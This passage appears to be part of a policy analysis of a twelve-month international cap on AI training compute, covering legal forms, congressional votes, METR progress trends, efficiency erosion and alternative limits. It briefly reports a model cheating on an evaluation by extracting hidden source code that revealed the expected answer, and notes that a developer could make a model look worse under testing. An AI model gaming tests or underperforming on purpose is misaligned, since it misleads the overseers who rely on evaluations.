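| Form | Time to take effect | Binding force | US authority needed | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25 clause in a signed treaty | The day of signature | Legally binding | The president's own powers if they cover the subject, otherwise an act of Congress | Either state, by notice |
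| Interim agreement approved by joint resolution | About four months, judging by 1972 | Legally binding | A vote of both houses | It lapses after a year; before that, either state on four months' notice |
| Matching statements | The same day | Political only | The president alone | Either leader, by announcement |

An Article 25 clause lets governments apply a treaty provisionally only once they have finished writing it, and in this example they are still negotiating. They would have to put the one-year cap into a short, separate treaty, sign it subject to ratification, and apply it until it is ratified.

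Matching statements are quick to make but a poor basis for checks, because a statement alone would not let either government order its companies to open their records.

The 1972 sequence would avoid most of these difficulties. The two governments would sign an interim agreement and promise to observe it from that day, and the president would ask Congress for a joint resolution. The SALT I resolution took 127 days, more than a third of this agreement's term. That standstill promise would cover a similar delay, and the legal obligation would be in place before the renewal decision.

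Congress might be receptive. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the new House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. A joint resolution can pass with a simple majority, but opponents can require 60 senators to end debate. If every Democrat supported the cap, it would need four more senators as a joint resolution and eleven more as a treaty. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably find 60 votes. His main worry is a presidential veto, which would not arise if the president had negotiated the agreement. But President Trump has opposed binding limits, and Congress cannot make him negotiate an agreement.

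#### Whether section 303(b) applies

Section 303(b) probably does not apply to a cap on civilian training, since commercial models are not obviously armaments. A senator could object that the military buys the same models, so capping what companies train also limits what the Pentagon can have. This objection will get stronger as the armed forces rely more on commercial AI.

Neither government would trust a cap that exempted military training, since a company could then train a larger model under a military contract. A president could still exempt it to avoid the question of whether the statute applies, but the cap would not be worth having. Including the armed forces makes it much more likely that the statute applies, but the joint resolution settles the matter whether or not it does.

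### How far AI moves while governments wait

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. On METR's original chart, this length doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). After m months, the length grows by a factor of

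2^(m/4)

This allows a comparison with the delays in arms control. The last column shows the growth if progress were half as fast.

| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling took eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I standstill | 130 days | about 1 | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| New START, from signature to entry into force | 303 days | about 2.5 | 5.6 times | 2.4 times |
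| The twelve-month cap | 365 days | 3 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Full term of the SALT I Interim Agreement | 5 years | 15 | about 33,000 times | about 180 times |

If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every four months, it would grow from one hour now to some 16 working years in five years. This is not a forecast, but it shows why governments could set a five-year limit on launchers in 1972 and could not sensibly set one on AI today. Whether the doubling time is four months or eight makes little difference over a few months but a very large one over five years.

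#### How reliable the four-month figure is

METR mostly uses tasks that a computer can check, and models do worse on work that needs judgment. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that progress on some of them is still exponential. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

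Cheating also affects the results. METR (2026) found in June that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the benchmarks are misleading. Using internal company data, he estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Predictions based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

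The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support a middle position. The success rate of AI agents rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. METR's rate, one doubling every four months, would give 1.75 doublings in that time. A four-month doubling time is reasonable for planning at the success rates METR uses, but it probably overstates how quickly AI is becoming reliable in real work.

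Progress may also be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If the doubling time across the industry fell to two months, a wait as long as New START's would cover five doublings.

### How the cap erodes

These growth rates describe AI development without a cap. A cap stops growth from larger training runs but, as Finke points out, not growth from better data and algorithms.

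The best-known estimate of how fast training methods improve dates from 2024. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table shows, for different rates of improvement, how much computing would have been needed on the day of signature to match a later run at the cap.

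| Computing needed halves every | A run at the cap after 12 months is worth | Monthly cut that would keep the cap level |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 5% |
| 8 months | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 8% |
| 5 months | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 13% |
| 4 months | 8 × 10²⁷ | 16% |

The last row covers the possibility that AI is now speeding up this kind of research. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI and rules out faster growth in computing as the cause. But METR measured how capable the models were, not how efficiently the company trained them, so its figure does not convert directly into a halving time.

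A cap would slow progress even as better methods eroded it. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Better methods got more out of the same computing, and together the two produced a gain of roughly 13-fold a year. Under a fixed cap, better methods alone would produce a gain of about threefold a year.

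The cap also frees chips for other uses, much as SALT I limited launchers but left room for more warheads. Developers who cannot train larger models can use those chips to run thousands of experiments on small ones, which is how they find better methods. The cap could therefore erode faster than the historical rate suggests.

Negotiators could lower the cap every month by the percentage in the table. At 8 percent a month, it would fall to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ by the end of the year, and companies would no longer be allowed to train models as large as those they already sell. Governments that would accept a standstill might refuse such a cut. For a single year, leaving the cap fixed, accepting that it will loosen about threefold, and lowering it on renewal is probably better. If the cap stayed the same for a second year, it would loosen eightfold in total.

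### Limits on something other than computing per model

Several proposals from late 2026 would restrict the research process itself, leaving less room for erosion. Larsen and Dean would cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. In their example of a company without restrictions, this share is 64 percent. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They do not expect this to be enough by itself and want governments to use the year to adopt a more durable policy. The cap would restrict small experiments that a limit on each model would not cover, but auditors would have to judge the purpose of every project, and Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot crisply define which work counts as making models more capable.

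Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next one, and to let an agency extend that wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that the plan has no safeguard against the officials who would hold this power. Two governments could require that both agree to every extension, so that neither holds the power alone, but then either could end the wait by refusing.

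elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a cap on research computing about as good as such a waiting period, or slightly better. They would ideally have both, since the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has lasting effects.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not pass them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means a better model. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say what the limit should be or when it might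 start.

More efficient training would not weaken a perplexity limit, because the limit applies to how well a model predicts text rather than to the computing used to train it. However, later training on specific tasks can improve a model a lot without making it much better at predicting text. Inspectors also cannot measure perplexity from satellite images, and a developer could make a model look worse than it is when they test it.

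All three alternatives require checks inside companies, and auditors who could do this in two rival countries do not exist yet. A cap on computing per model is cruder, but the governments could start checking it with satellites and lists of sites. They could use the twelve months to train auditors and test the other limits at a few companies, then decide which belong in the full treaty.
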